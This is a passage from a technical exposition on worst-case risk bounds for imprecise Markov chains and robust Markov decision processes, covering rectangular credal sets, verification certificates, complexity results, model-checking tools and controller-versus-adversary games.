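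Conditional value-at-risk, the average harm in the worst fraction r of cases, is not time-consistent when we apply it to the total harm of a process. Grand-Clément shows that this is because its credal set limits the probability of each whole path to 1/r times the reference probability, so how much the probabilities can change at one step depends on how much they change at the others. For example, let r = 0.5, and let a fair coin decide between a certain harm of 1 and a gamble with harm 2 with probability 1/4 and harm 0 otherwise. After the coin lands, the conditional value-at-risk is 1 either way. Before it lands, the value is (2 × 1/8 + 1 × 3/8)/0.5 = 1.25. A supervisor with a limit of 1 would therefore reject the process before the coin lands, even though they would accept it after either outcome.

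The time-consistent alternative applies the risk measure at each step to the value from the next step. This corresponds to a rectangular set, in which each one-step probability is at most 1/r times its reference value. In the example it gives 1. In other cases it is much higher than the one-off measure. Suppose each of two independent steps causes harm 1 with probability 0.1, and let r = 0.1. Total harm averages 1.1 over the worst tenth of cases, but the step-by-step measure gives 2 because it raises the probability of harm to 1 at both steps.

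So the step-by-step value does not bound the one-off value in either direction. The theorem about smaller sets does not apply, because the one-off set contains distributions that violate the one-step limits. In the first example, the worst distribution in the one-off set makes the gamble's bad result certain, although the one-step limit on that result is 2 × 1/4 = 1/2. A verifier who needs a bound on the conditional value-at-risk of total harm cannot use the step-by-step value instead.

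### Imprecise Markov chains

In a Markov chain, the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state. An imprecise Markov chain has a credal set C_x for each state x instead of a single distribution. For a function f of the state, let Tf(x) be the largest expected value of f over C_x. If harm depends only on the state after n steps, the recursion applies T to the harm function n times, so the amount of computation does not grow with the number of histories.

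As with the coin, the model allows the unknown probabilities to be constant, vary with time, or depend on the whole history. If the harm depends only on the state after n steps, time-varying and history-dependent probabilities have the same worst case, because the maximum in the recursion depends only on the time and the current state. Constant probabilities can have a smaller worst case.

Suppose a device starts in state A and, at each step it is in A, moves to B with an unknown probability q between 0.1 and 0.9. From B it always moves to C, where it stays. Harm occurs if the device is in B after exactly two steps. If q is the same at both steps, the probability of harm is (1 − q) × q, which is at most 0.25. The recursion uses q = 0.1 for the first step and q = 0.9 for the second, which gives 0.81.

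The gap closes when harm accumulates forever, with each step's harm given a fixed fraction of the previous step's weight, and the probabilities out of different states are unrelated. Grand-Clément proves that an adversary then gains nothing by varying the probabilities over time. The remaining problem is the same at every visit to a state, so the same distribution is worst each time. With a deadline, the worst distribution can also depend on the time remaining. The recursion then treats each state as a separate copy at each step, which allows its probabilities to change.

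### Rectangularity with states and actions

In a Markov decision process, a controller chooses an action in each state, and the probabilities of the next state depend on both. Two influential 2005 papers, one by Garud Iyengar and the other by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, analyze the case where these probabilities are unknown and vary independently for each pair of state and action. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem (2013) required independence only between states, so the probabilities for different actions in one state may be linked.

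The difference matters when the controller randomises. Suppose exactly one of two doors has a trap behind it, and the controller picks a door at random. If the adversary must place the trap before the pick, the probability of harm is 1/2. A set with independence between actions also contains the case where both doors have traps, so the worst-case probability rises to 1.

Grand-Clément proves that independence between states is the weakest condition that always works. Take a compact set of transition probabilities. The equation that combines one-step worst cases gives the correct optimal value for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor exactly when the convex hull of the set is rectangular between states. (The optimal value is the best that a controller can guarantee over the hull.)

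The proof depends on whether, for any values of the next states, some member of the set is worst in every state at once. If so, minimising a linear function over the set gives the same result as minimising it over the full product of the one-state sets. By separation, the set and that product must then have the same hull. Only the hull matters, so a set that isn't rectangular can still meet the condition. The four corners of a square form a rectangular set. Adding the centre point makes the set non-rectangular, but it still meets the condition because the centre is never the only worst case.

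### When the set is not rectangular

Computing the true worst case can be very hard when the steps share unknown parameters. For example, suppose we replace the two-toss coin with a die that has n faces and a fixed but completely unknown distribution p. We join some pairs of faces to form a graph, and harm occurs if two successive throws give joined faces. The probability of harm is the sum of p(i) × p(j) over all ordered pairs of joined faces. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, its largest value is 1 − 1/k, where k is the size of the largest group of faces that are all joined to one another.

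For a coin with its two faces joined, k = 2 and the value is 0.5. But finding k in a general graph is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. Grand-Clément uses this to prove that evaluating the worst case is NP-hard even when all states share a single unknown distribution. ChatGPT found the proof. The recursion is easy to run on the same problem, but it gives 1 as soon as any two faces are joined, so it gives no useful information about the graph.

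The hardness comes from harm that depends on pairs of successive states. Suppose instead that harm depends only on the current state and action, and that every transition distribution is a known mixture of a few unknown distributions that vary independently, such as those of the weather or a shared supplier's quality. The value of reaching a given next state is then the same whichever state the system comes from, so one choice of the unknown distributions is worst everywhere. For discounted totals without a deadline, Grand-Clément shows that the recursion is exact for such sets, although they are generally not rectangular.

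Enlarging the state can also keep the recursion exact. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, the transition probabilities may depart from their normal values at most a fixed number of times. Suppose a system runs for ten steps, at most two of them bad, and fails with probability 0.01 on a normal step and 0.1 on a bad one. If the recursion ignores the limit on bad steps, the upper probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. If the state also records how many bad steps are still allowed, the recursion gives the exact value, 1 − 0.9² × 0.99⁸, or about 0.25.

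More generally, a set is k-rectangular if the past can leave at most k different sets of possibilities for the future. Ordinary rectangular sets have k = 1, and a set that allows at most two bad steps has k = 3. A coin with a fixed unknown bias is not k-rectangular for any finite k, because each possible bias leaves a different set of possibilities for the future. Grand-Clément points out that a controller using the extra information must observe the transition probabilities, not just the resulting states. A verifier checking a system with no choices left to make does not have this difficulty.

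For the fixed coin, the verifier can split the range of biases from 0.1 to 0.9 into eight intervals of width 0.1, run the recursion on each and keep the largest result. On the interval from 0.4 to 0.5, the second toss differs from heads with probability at most 0.6 and from tails with probability at most 0.5. The recursion gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55, and no other interval gives more. With eighty intervals, the bound falls to 0.505. The bound is valid however finely the range is split, but with several unknown parameters, the number of pieces is the product of the numbers of intervals for each.

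Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) use a similar decomposition in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*. They consider the ball of all transition probabilities within a given total distance of an estimate, where an error in one state leaves less room for errors elsewhere. This ball is not rectangular, but it is a union of infinitely many rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the total error among the states and actions. Within each of these sets, the worst case shifts the estimated probabilities in a single common direction. They use this to write the worst case over the whole ball as one optimisation problem that uses only quantities from the estimated model, and they derive an evaluation algorithm from it.

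Kumar and colleagues motivate this by noting that the smallest rectangular set around a ball can have exponentially more volume than the ball. In ten dimensions, a ball fills only about 0.25 per cent of the cube around it. The volume comparison exaggerates the effect on a harm bound, which depends on how far the set extends in one direction. The maximum sum of the ten coordinates is only about 3.2 times as large over the cube as over the ball. Kumar and colleagues also argue that the NP-hardness proof for general sets does not carry over to these balls, because it needs sets with many separate linear constraints. That removes one reason to think the problem is intractable, but it does not prove that a fast exact method exists.

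## How are bounds checked for Markov decision processes with uncertain probabilities?

In a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, the controller's action a in state s causes harm h(s, a) and moves the system to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′). A policy is a rule for picking actions, which may use the whole history and may randomise. A verifier may want to bound either the probability of ever reaching a harmful state or the total expected harm, with harm t steps ahead weighted by γᵗ for a discount factor γ below 1.

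A convex Markov decision process replaces each distribution P(s, a, ·) with a closed convex credal set C(s, a). In an interval Markov decision process, C(s, a) contains every distribution whose probabilities lie between given lower and upper limits. Unless stated otherwise, the adversary may choose from each set independently at every visit, so the sets are rectangular and the one-step recursion is exact.

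### The robust Bellman operator

Let U_{s,a} be the upper expectation of C(s, a), and let V(s) be an estimate of the worst-case total harm from state s. The robust Bellman operator B updates the estimate:

(BV)(s) = minimum over a of [ h(s, a) + γ × U_{s,a}(V) ].

Each update therefore evaluates one upper expectation per state and action. A program that can evaluate U_{s,a} never has to store or search the set C(s, a).

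If two estimates differ by at most d in every state, their upper expectations also differ by at most d, so one update brings the estimates within γd of each other. Repeated updates therefore converge to a unique solution V* of V = BV, which is the smallest worst-case total the controller can guarantee.

A verifier doesn't need to trust the software that computed an estimate V. Suppose that one further update raises no value by more than d, so that BV ≤ V + d. Let W = V + d/(1 − γ). Adding a constant to a function adds the same constant to its upper expectation, so

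BW = BV + γd/(1 − γ) ≤ V + d + γd/(1 − γ) = W.

Since B is monotone, further updates of W never increase it, and they converge to V*, so W is an upper bound on V*. With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.001, the safety margin is 0.01.

### Evaluating one upper expectation

Suppose an attempted repair has three possible results, with harms 1, 0.5 and 0 and probabilities in the ranges 0.1–0.4, 0.2–0.6 and 0.3–0.7. We can find the highest expected harm by starting with the lower limits, which add up to 0.6, and assigning the remaining 0.4 to the most harmful results first. The worst result gets 0.3, which brings it to its upper limit, and the next one gets the last 0.1. The worst distribution is therefore (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), with expected harm 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55. Any other permitted distribution would move probability from a more harmful result to a less harmful one. If the alternative to repair has a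 known expected harm of 0.6, the controller should repair.

Sorting n possible next states takes about n log n steps. The program must sort again after each update because the ranking of the states may have changed.

Checking the answer takes a single number z. Harm above z counts most at the upper limits and harm below z counts least at the lower limits, so for every permitted p,

E_p(V) ≤ z + sum of upper(s′) × max(V(s′) − z, 0) − sum of lower(s′) × max(z − V(s′), 0).

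In the example, z = 0.5 gives 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55. Other values of z also give valid bounds, such as 0.6 for z = 1. The verifier should also check that the lower limits add up to at most 1 and the upper limits to at least 1, since otherwise the set is empty.

Other shapes of set need other methods. Take the same three harms and a reference distribution (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), under which expected harm is 0.35:

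- **L1 balls** limit the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. If that sum is at most 0.2, the adversary can move 0.1 of probability, and does best to move it from harm 0 to harm 1, which gives 0.45. Sorting is enough here too.
- **Likelihood sets** contain the distributions p that make observed frequencies q reasonably likely, in the sense that the sum of q(s′) × log(q(s′)/p(s′)) is at most some δ. For any z above the largest harm, the inequality between weighted arithmetic and geometric means gives E_p(V) ≤ z − e^(−δ) × product of (z − V(s′))^q(s′). With δ = 0.05 and z = 1.8, the bound is 0.48. Finding the best z is a search in one dimension.
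- **Relative-entropy balls** exchange the roles of p and q in that sum. If the limit is β, the upper expectation is the smallest value, over all γ > 0, of the entropic functional from finance (with parameter γ) plus β/γ. This γ is not the discount factor.
- **General polytopes** need one linear program for each state and action at every update. If the polytope comes as a list of corners, evaluating each corner also works.

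The amount of computation also depends on how the set is described. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) notes that describing an L1 ball takes exponentially many linear inequalities if they involve only the probabilities. With an extra variable for the absolute change in each probability, the number of inequalities is proportional to the number of states.

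### Bounds in temporal logic

Engineers often state requirements in Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic (PCTL). Its formulas express claims such as "with probability at least 0.99, the request will eventually be served", and these claims can be nested. The "bounded until" operator adds a deadline, counted in steps.

Puggelli, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties*, check these formulas from the inside out. For each probability claim, they find the worst case in every state and mark the states that satisfy the claim. Here the actions and the distributions both work towards the worst case. Let x_s be an upper bound on the probability of reaching the target from s. The exact values are the smallest x_s that satisfy

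x_s ≥ U_{s,a}(x) for every action a,

once a graph search has settled the states where the probability is 0 or 1. For intervals, the verifier can replace U_{s,a}(x) with the formula in z above, treat z and the positive and negative parts as extra variables, and solve a single linear program for the whole system. Its solution contains a certificate for every state and action.

This method checks PCTL formulas without bounded until in polynomial time. The best earlier upper bound on the complexity for interval sets was co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs that can be checked in polynomial time. The result covers interval, likelihood and ellipsoidal sets. For likelihood and ellipsoidal sets, the program is convex but not linear, and the computed probabilities are accurate to a chosen tolerance. Puggelli and colleagues also assume that each transition is possible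 under every distribution in its set or under none.

The running time for bounded until also grows in proportion to the deadline. For an ordinary Markov chain, repeatedly squaring the transition matrix covers a million steps in about twenty multiplications. With credal sets, the worst distribution can change at each step, so the calculation needs a million updates.

In one case study, several processes toss coins to reach an agreement. If every coin is fair, the guaranteed probability that they all settle on one particular value rises towards 0.5 as a design parameter R increases. If a single process may bias its coin by 1 per cent, that probability soon begins to fall as R grows. With a 15 per cent bias, it quickly drops to 0. A designer who checked only the fair version would choose too large an R.

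### Probabilities that are fixed once

An interval Markov chain is an interval Markov decision process with only one action. Its intervals can also be read as describing a family of ordinary chains, one of which is the true one. Puggelli and colleagues show that, as with discounted harm, the result of checking a single bound on the probability of ever reaching harm is the same under both readings.

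Logical combinations of bounds are harder to check. Suppose state s leads to A with a fixed probability between 0.4 and 0.6 and otherwise to B, and the requirement is "A follows with probability at least 0.5, or B does". Every chain in the family meets it, because one of the two probabilities must be at least 0.5. But the inside-out method rejects it, because neither half holds for all distributions. An exact method must track the shared unknown probability across both halves. In 2008 Krishnendu Chatterjee, Koushik Sen and Thomas Henzinger gave PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, as the best known upper bound on the complexity of this case.

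Negating a formula can lead a verifier to assume a guarantee that does not hold. In Puggelli and colleagues' semantics, "not (A follows with probability at least 0.5)" holds at state s if even one permitted distribution gives A a probability below 0.5, whatever the others give. To guarantee that A stays below 0.5 under every permitted distribution, the verifier must write "A follows with probability below 0.5".

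### When the controller opposes the adversary

If the controller tries to reduce harm, x_s only has to be at least the smallest of the upper expectations over the actions. This condition is not convex, so the single linear program no longer works.

Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, analyses discounted totals when linear inequalities describe each set C(s, a). For a fixed policy that picks one action in each state, a linear program finds the worst case in polynomial time. Deciding whether some policy meets a given threshold is therefore in NP, since a policy that meets it serves as a short proof. The problem is also in co-NP, because a short proof that no policy meets the threshold can consist of one corner of each C(s, a), which leaves an ordinary decision process to solve. Pérez also shows that a polynomial-time method would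 solve parity games, a class of two-player games on graphs, in polynomial time, which is a long-standing open problem. Policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates and improves a policy, takes polynomial time when the discount factor is fixed. If the sets link different actions in the same state, the best policy may have to randomise, and the upper bound rises to PSPACE.

Other requirements concern infinite runs, such as "the drone returns to its base infinitely often and never crashes". Properties that a finite automaton can recognise on infinite runs are called ω-regular. Asadi and colleagues solve them exactly in polynomial time for robust Markov chains, another name for imprecise ones. They first find the states from which the adversary can violate the property with certainty. The worst-case probability of a violation is the largest probability of reaching those states. A linear program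 computes this probability. Its unknowns are the expected number of visits x_s to each state and the expected number of moves f_{s,s′} between states. The limits A·p ≤ b on a distribution p = f_s/x_s become A·f_s ≤ x_s·b, which is linear in f_s and x_s.

When a controller chooses the actions, Asadi and colleagues show that the threshold problem is in both NP and co-NP and is at least as hard as the corresponding problem for stochastic parity games. Their policy iteration algorithm uses polynomial memory, but they prove only an exponential upper bound on the number of rounds.

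Long-run average reward has no discounting to make the updates converge. In 2024, Chatterjee and colleagues reduced this problem to stochastic games, which puts it in both NP and co-NP when the input lists every corner of the sets. *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (2025) shows that a solver for average rewards can also decide whether a controller can reach a goal with certainty, using a reduction that does not enlarge the model.

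All these results assume that the controller sees the current state. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the controller sees only partial observations, no algorithm can decide in general whether the controller can keep the system safe with a given probability.

### What the results of autumn 2026 change

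In November 2026 OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The number of arithmetic steps in such an algorithm depends on the numbers of variables and constraints, but not on how many digits the data have. Finding one was one of two big open problems in optimisation, and *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, 2026) discusses the solutions to both.

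The algorithm improves several of the bounds above but doesn't move any problem into a smaller class such as P. PCTL checking without deadlines for intervals and the linear program for robust Markov chains now take strongly polynomial time. So does policy iteration for discounted totals with polytopes and a fixed discount factor, because Pérez had shown that its linear programs were the only obstacle to a strongly polynomial bound. Likelihood and ellipsoidal sets do not lead to linear programs, and deadlines still require one update per step. The problem with a controller and an adversary is not known to reduce to a linear program of polynomial size.

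Two October results affect these harder cases more. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games that run in quasipolynomial time, which grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. Latha and colleagues' reduction produces a game whose size is proportional to the input's, so threshold problems for models with listed corners also take quasipolynomial time. If the input gives inequalities instead, the game can be exponentially larger than the input. The collection also places certain statements about real numbers in the counting hierarchy, a class inside PSPACE. Pérez had written the problem with linked actions as a statement of this form, so the upper bound for that problem falls to the counting hierarchy.

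### When to stop updating

Without discounting, values can change very little between updates while still being far from correct. Suppose that in each round a system causes harm with probability 0.0001, stops safely with probability 0.0001, and otherwise continues. The true probability of harm is 0.5. If updates start from 0, the first one gives 0.0001, and a rule that stops when values change by less than 0.001 would report that number.

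Updates that start from 1 give a valid upper bound at every stage, but the bound may never decrease. For example, if the adversary can either stay in a state or take a gamble with harm 0.1, the update is V = max(V, 0.1), so an estimate of 1 stays at 1 even though the true worst case is 0.1.

Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, compute both the lower and upper sequences for the probability that the controller meets its requirement, and give an example in which the gap between them never closes. They therefore multiply the upper values by a factor slightly below 1 at each update and stop when these values fall to the lower ones. The reported value is safe to rely on because it never exceeds the true guaranteed probability. It approaches the true value as the factor approaches 1, but the theorem does not specify how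 close to 1 the factor must be for a given model.

The induction rule for loops avoids the problem for upper bounds on harm. A guess W is a valid upper bound if it is at least 1 in the harmful states, non-negative everywhere, and not increased by an update. This holds even if the equation has several solutions. In the example with the gamble, W = 0.1 meets these conditions. A computer can check W in exact arithmetic, which also removes rounding errors. With a deadline of k steps, exactly k updates give the answer, so no stopping rule is needed.

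### Where the intervals come from

Intervals may come from repeated trials. In a model with 1,000 transitions, all the intervals are correct together with probability at least 0.99 if each fails with probability at most 0.00001. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of about 0.025 on each side after 10,000 trials of an action. So with probability at least 0.99 over the data, the true process lies in the set, in which case the bound on harm holds for it.

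If a transition never occurs in 10,000 trials, its true probability could still be as high as about 0.0012 at the same level of confidence. A sound interval therefore runs from 0 to about 0.0012. Setting the probability to exactly 0 is justified only if other evidence shows that the transition is impossible.

A lower limit of 0 can also change whether an event is certain. If each retry succeeds with probability between 0.001 and 0.1, one eventually succeeds with probability 1, but if the range starts at 0, the adversary can prevent success forever. Bahmani and colleagues call a model stable if every possible transition has a positive lower limit. For stable models, verifiers can use the automata that work for ordinary decision processes, but other models need a more restrictive kind. Bahmani and colleagues say that models learned by reinforcement learning are naturally stable, because every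 observed transition has a positive estimated probability. This is true only if every possible transition is known from the data or another source.

Verifiers also use intervals to approximate systems with continuous states. They divide the state space into regions and find the smallest and largest probability of moving from any point of one region to another region. For example, suppose the next state is 0.5x plus noise that is uniform between −1 and 1. From a point x between 0 and 1, the probability of landing above 1 is 0.25x, so the interval for this transition is 0 to 0.25. Splitting the starting region in half narrows the intervals to 0 to 0.125 and 0.125 to 0.25, but adds a state. The adversary may choose again at each visit, which is appropriate here because the system may return to a different point of the region. The resulting bound holds for every starting point in the region,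 provided that the model of the dynamics and noise is correct.

Badings (2025) studies a different guarantee for models with a few unknown parameters and a prior distribution over them. The method draws parameter values and verifies the resulting ordinary models. The results are "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high confidence the bound holds for most parameter values under the prior, whereas a worst-case bound holds for all of them.

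### Tools

The widely used probabilistic model checkers PRISM and Storm both accept interval models, and *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build and check them from Python. *IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024) presents a more specialised package that runs the updates in parallel on ordinary processors or graphics cards, and reports large savings in time and memory over earlier tools. According to the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), the package now also handles "orthogonally decoupled" models, which keep separate intervals for each coordinate of the next state. On a grid of 100 by 100 regions, this means 200 intervals for each state and action instead of 10,000.

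The number of transitions usually limits what a tool can handle. The largest model Bahmani and colleagues checked, a drone flying to a target in disturbed air, has at most 2,430 states but 14.9 million transitions, or more than 6,000 per state. They also checked spacecraft models with up to 7,200 states and 6 million transitions, using eight processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory. Besides value iteration, they tested a method that improves the adversary's strategy instead of the controller's. On a model with 1,600 states, it converged in about five rounds, but each round took longer, so the running times were similar.

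The best method depends on how many next states each action allows. Asadi and colleagues compared their policy iteration with an explicit translation into a stochastic game, using a laptop-class processor and a 120-second limit. When the number of next states grew with the square root of the model's size, the translation ran out of time at a few hundred states. Policy iteration solved inventory problems with about 1,200 states and was 10 to 100 times faster on the largest models both could solve. On a grid world with at most three next states per action, the translation was about ten times faster and handled more than 10,000 states.

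## What happens when a controller and an adversary both choose?

For each of the controller's actions, the robust Bellman operator finds the largest expected harm over a credal set, then takes the smallest of these values. A maximum of expected values is sublinear and a minimum is superlinear, but a minimum of maxima is usually neither. A verifier therefore can't rely on adding separate upper bounds to bound a sum, although other rules still hold.

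### The median of three numbers

Suppose three machines A, B and C can do a job, with harms f(A), f(B) and f(C). The controller takes one machine out of service, and an adversary then picks which of the other two does the job. The controller does best to remove the most harmful machine, so the resulting harm is the median:

med(f) = min( max(f(A), f(B)), max(f(B), f(C)), max(f(A), f(C)) ).

We met the median earlier as a map that no program with only demonic choice can produce. Two sums show why:

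- med(1, 0, 0) + med(0, 1, 0) = 0, but med(1, 1, 0) = 1, so the median is not subadditive.
- med(1, 1, 0) + med(0, 1, 1) = 2, but med(1, 2, 1) = 1, so it is not superadditive.

The median is neither an upper nor a lower expectation, so no single convex set represents it. A distribution p with E_p(f) ≤ med(f) for every f would give each machine probability 0, because the indicator of a single machine has median 0, and this is impossible. A distribution with E_p(f) ≥ med(f) for every f would give every pair of machines probability 1, which is also impossible.

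In the first sum, the controller can avoid a fault in A by removing A, or a fault in B by removing B, but cannot remove both. Adding the two separate guarantees gives a bound of 0 on a harm whose true value is 1.

In the three-outcome system introduced at the start, the certificate h = a + 9s gave a bound of 0.77 from the limits 0.32 on "minor or severe" and 0.05 on "severe". Suppose these limits instead describe what a controller can achieve, perhaps with a different strategy for each. The certificate is then no longer valid, and the verifier can use only one limit at a time. Since h ≤ 10a, the first limit gives 3.2, and since h ≤ 1 + 9s, the second gives 1.45. Without more information about the strategies, 1.45 is the best available bound. If a single strategy achieves both limits, an ordinary credal set describes the remaining uncertainty, and 0.77 is valid again.

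### A menu of credal sets

A collection of credal sets can represent what one set cannot. Let F be any functional on a finite list of outcomes that is monotone, respects non-negative multiples, and satisfies F(f + c) = F(f) + c for constants c. For each random variable g, let C_g be the set of distributions p with E_p(g) ≤ F(g). It is never empty, because F(g) is at least the smallest value of g. Then

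F(f) = minimum over g of [ maximum over p in C_g of E_p(f) ].

When g = f, the bracket is at most F(f). For any other g, the bracket equals, by linear programming duality, the lowest value of t·F(g) + c over all t ≥ 0 and c such that f ≤ t·g + c at every outcome. By the rules for F, every such t and c satisfy F(f) ≤ F(t·g + c) = t·F(g) + c, so the bracket is never below F(f).

F is the value of a two-stage game in which the controller picks a credal set from a menu and the adversary picks a distribution from that set. Reversing the inequalities expresses F as a maximum of lower expectations, where the adversary picks the set and the controller picks the distribution. When F is the median, the adversary in this second game removes the least harmful machine and the controller chooses between the other two.

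In *Just Previsions*, Goubault-Larrecq (2026) proves both representations for previsions, the positively homogeneous and Scott-continuous functionals of domain theory. On any topological space, every prevision P is a minimum of sublinear previsions. Scale a harm function h so that P(h) = 1, and let F(f) be the smallest t with f ≤ t·h. Then F is sublinear, F(h) ≤ 1, and F ≥ P because P(f) ≤ P(t·h) = t, so F(h) = P(h). Every prevision is also a supremum of superlinear ones, but only under mild conditions on the space. For any r < P(h), that proof needs a convex open set around h on which P stays above r, and such a set may not exist in a general space.

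The controller's menu, the set of sublinear previsions above P, is compact, so the controller always has a best option. To prove compactness by contradiction, suppose that the conditions F(h_i) > 1, for i in some infinite family, cover the menu but no finite subfamily does. Then for any finite group of the h_i, some F on the menu is at most 1 on each of them, and therefore on their mixtures. Since P ≤ F, P is also at most 1 on every mixture of the h_i and, by continuity, on the closure of the set of mixtures. This closed convex set defines a sublinear prevision above P that is at most 1 on every h_i, contradicting the assumption that the conditions cover the menu.

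Different menus can have the same functional. The median, for example, comes from a menu of three sets: the distributions on A and B, those on B and C, and those on A and C. Adding the triangle T with corners (½, ½, 0), (0, ½, ½) and (½, 0, ½) never helps the controller, because the upper expectation of T is the average of the two largest harms, which is never below the median. Yet T contains no mixture of the three original sets. If it contained a mixture with weight w on the set for B and C, the mixture's upper probability of A would be 1 − w. T's is ½, so w would have to be at least ½. By symmetry all three weights would have to be at least ½, which is impossible because they sum to 1.

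Convexity alone therefore can't single out one menu for each functional. Goubault-Larrecq uses the largest menu, which consists of all sublinear previsions above P. By the sandwich theorem, a superlinear prevision lies below a sublinear one exactly when their sets of valuations share a member, so every set on the controller's menu intersects every set on the adversary's. With three machines, for example, any two pairs have a machine in common.

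### Angelic choice in programs

A choice in a program is called angelic if the controller makes it and demonic if the adversary does. Working backwards, the verifier takes the smaller of the two harms at an angelic choice and the larger at a demonic one. McIver and Morgan (2001), in *Demonic, angelic and unbounded probabilistic choices in sequential programs*, arrange the transformers that describe this backward calculation in layers. Programs whose only choices are random give linear transformers, demonic choice adds minima of guaranteed benefits, and angelic choice adds maxima of those minima. McIver and Morgan build each layer from the one below, as Ralph-Johan Back and Joakim von Wright had done for programs without probabilities. Their results also cover infinite state spaces.

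The healthiness conditions show exactly what angelic choice destroys. Morgan and McIver (1999), in *An expectation-transformer model for probabilistic temporal logic*, split McIver–Morgan sublinearity into five conditions on a transformer T. Besides feasibility, monotonicity and scaling, there are two more:

- truncation, T(f ⊖ c) ≥ T(f) ⊖ c;
- subdistributivity, T(p·f + (1 − p)·g) ≥ p·T(f) + (1 − p)·T(g) for p between 0 and 1.

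Of the five conditions, only subdistributivity fails when the controller can also choose. On a finite state space, the other four are enough to represent T as a game, with a menu of sets of subdistributions at each initial state. Truncation implies T(f + c) ≤ T(f) + c for c ≥ 0, so the menu argument works with subdistributions and non-negative constants.

### Stochastic games

Goubault-Larrecq (2007) motivates the subject with cryptographic protocols in *An Introduction to Capacities, Games, and Previsions*. An attacker can intercept, forge and redirect messages, while the honest participants follow fixed rules that may include random moves. The question is how likely the attacker is to reach a bad state, such as one in which it knows a secret key. If the honest participants can also choose their moves, the protocol becomes a turn-based stochastic game, in which the controller, the adversary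 or chance determines the next move in each state. When the players care only about the probability of reaching a target, it is a simple stochastic game, a class that Anne Condon introduced to complexity theory.

Morgan and McIver use an example with two coins. A thin coin lands heads or tails with probability ½ each, and a fat coin lands heads, tails or on its edge with probability ⅓ each. After heads, someone flips either coin. After tails, someone flips the fat coin or does nothing. Let the adversary choose after heads and the controller after tails, and let landing on the edge be the harm. If x and y are the probabilities of eventual harm after heads and after tails, then

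x = max( ½x + ½y, ⅓x + ⅓y + ⅓ ),

y = min( y, ⅓x + ⅓y + ⅓ ).

The controller can choose to do nothing forever, so y = 0. The adversary's best choice is then to flip the fat coin, so x = ⅓x + ⅓, which gives x = ½. The equations have infinitely many other solutions, with x = (1 + y)/2 for any y between 0 and 1. As with loops, the true value is the least solution, which here is x = ½ and y = 0.

The induction rule for upper bounds still works. A non-negative function W bounds the value if it is at least 1 in harmful states, at least the smallest result of any action in the controller's states, at least the largest result in the adversary's states, and at least the average in chance states. This holds because the controller can take the action with the smallest result in each state. Once those actions are fixed, only the adversary has choices, and W is a superinvariant for the remaining model.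 The argument needs monotonicity but not subadditivity. In the example, the pair x = 0.6, y = 0.2 passes the check, so 0.6 is a valid upper bound after heads. The corresponding check for lower bounds fails here too, since x = 0.9, y = 0.8 solves the equations even though 0.9 is above that upper bound.

In a finite game of this kind, both players have optimal strategies that are memoryless (they depend only on the current state), and neither player needs to randomise. The controller can take any action that attains the minimum, but an action that attains the maximum may not be optimal for the adversary. For example, if the adversary could also do nothing after heads, that action would attain the maximum of ½, but repeating it forever would cause no harm.

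### The quantitative mu-calculus

Some requirements, such as "the server always eventually responds", concern behaviour that never ends. The mu-calculus expresses them with least and greatest fixed points, and Morgan and McIver interpret its formulas as numbers between 0 and 1. "Next A" is the guaranteed expected value of A after one step. "Eventually A" is the least X with X = max(A, next X), and "always A" is the greatest X with X = min(A, next X).

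The operation for "and" must not overstate the probability that two events occur together. Suppose a step leads to x, y or z with probability ⅓ each. The events "x or y" and "y or z" each have probability ⅔, but they occur together only at y, with probability ⅓. The minimum of the two probabilities is ⅔ and their product is 4/9, so both are too high to serve as guarantees. The earlier rule for combining guarantees, a + b ⊖ 1, gives ⅓, so it is adopted as "and".

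A formula also describes a game. A position consists of a state and a place in the formula. One player chooses at each maximum and the other at each minimum. At "next", the adversary picks a distribution and chance picks the state. If the game reaches a basic formula, it ends, and the payoff is that formula's value in the current state. If the game never ends, the players keep returning to some fixed points, and the payoff is 0 if the outermost of these is a least fixed point and 1 if it is a greatest one.

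In 2002 McIver and Morgan proved that, for finite state spaces, the number from the fixed-point calculation equals the value of this game, however deeply the fixed points are nested. The proof covers systems with both demonic and angelic choice. They also proved that both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current position.

Because the transformer and game semantics agree, a verifier can calculate with transformers and interpret the answer as a game. However, the superinvariant check covers only part of the logic, because it bounds a least fixed point from above. If the harm is that a fault recurs forever, the formula's outermost fixed point is a greatest fixed point, and finding an upper bound on it is as difficult as finding a lower bound on a loop.

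### Why the order of choice matters

In a turn-based game, each player sees the earlier moves, but sometimes the controller must commit without knowing the adversary's choice. Suppose exactly one of two sites will flood, and the probability that it is site A is between 0.3 and 0.6. The controller stores the only backup at one site, and harm is 1 if that site floods.

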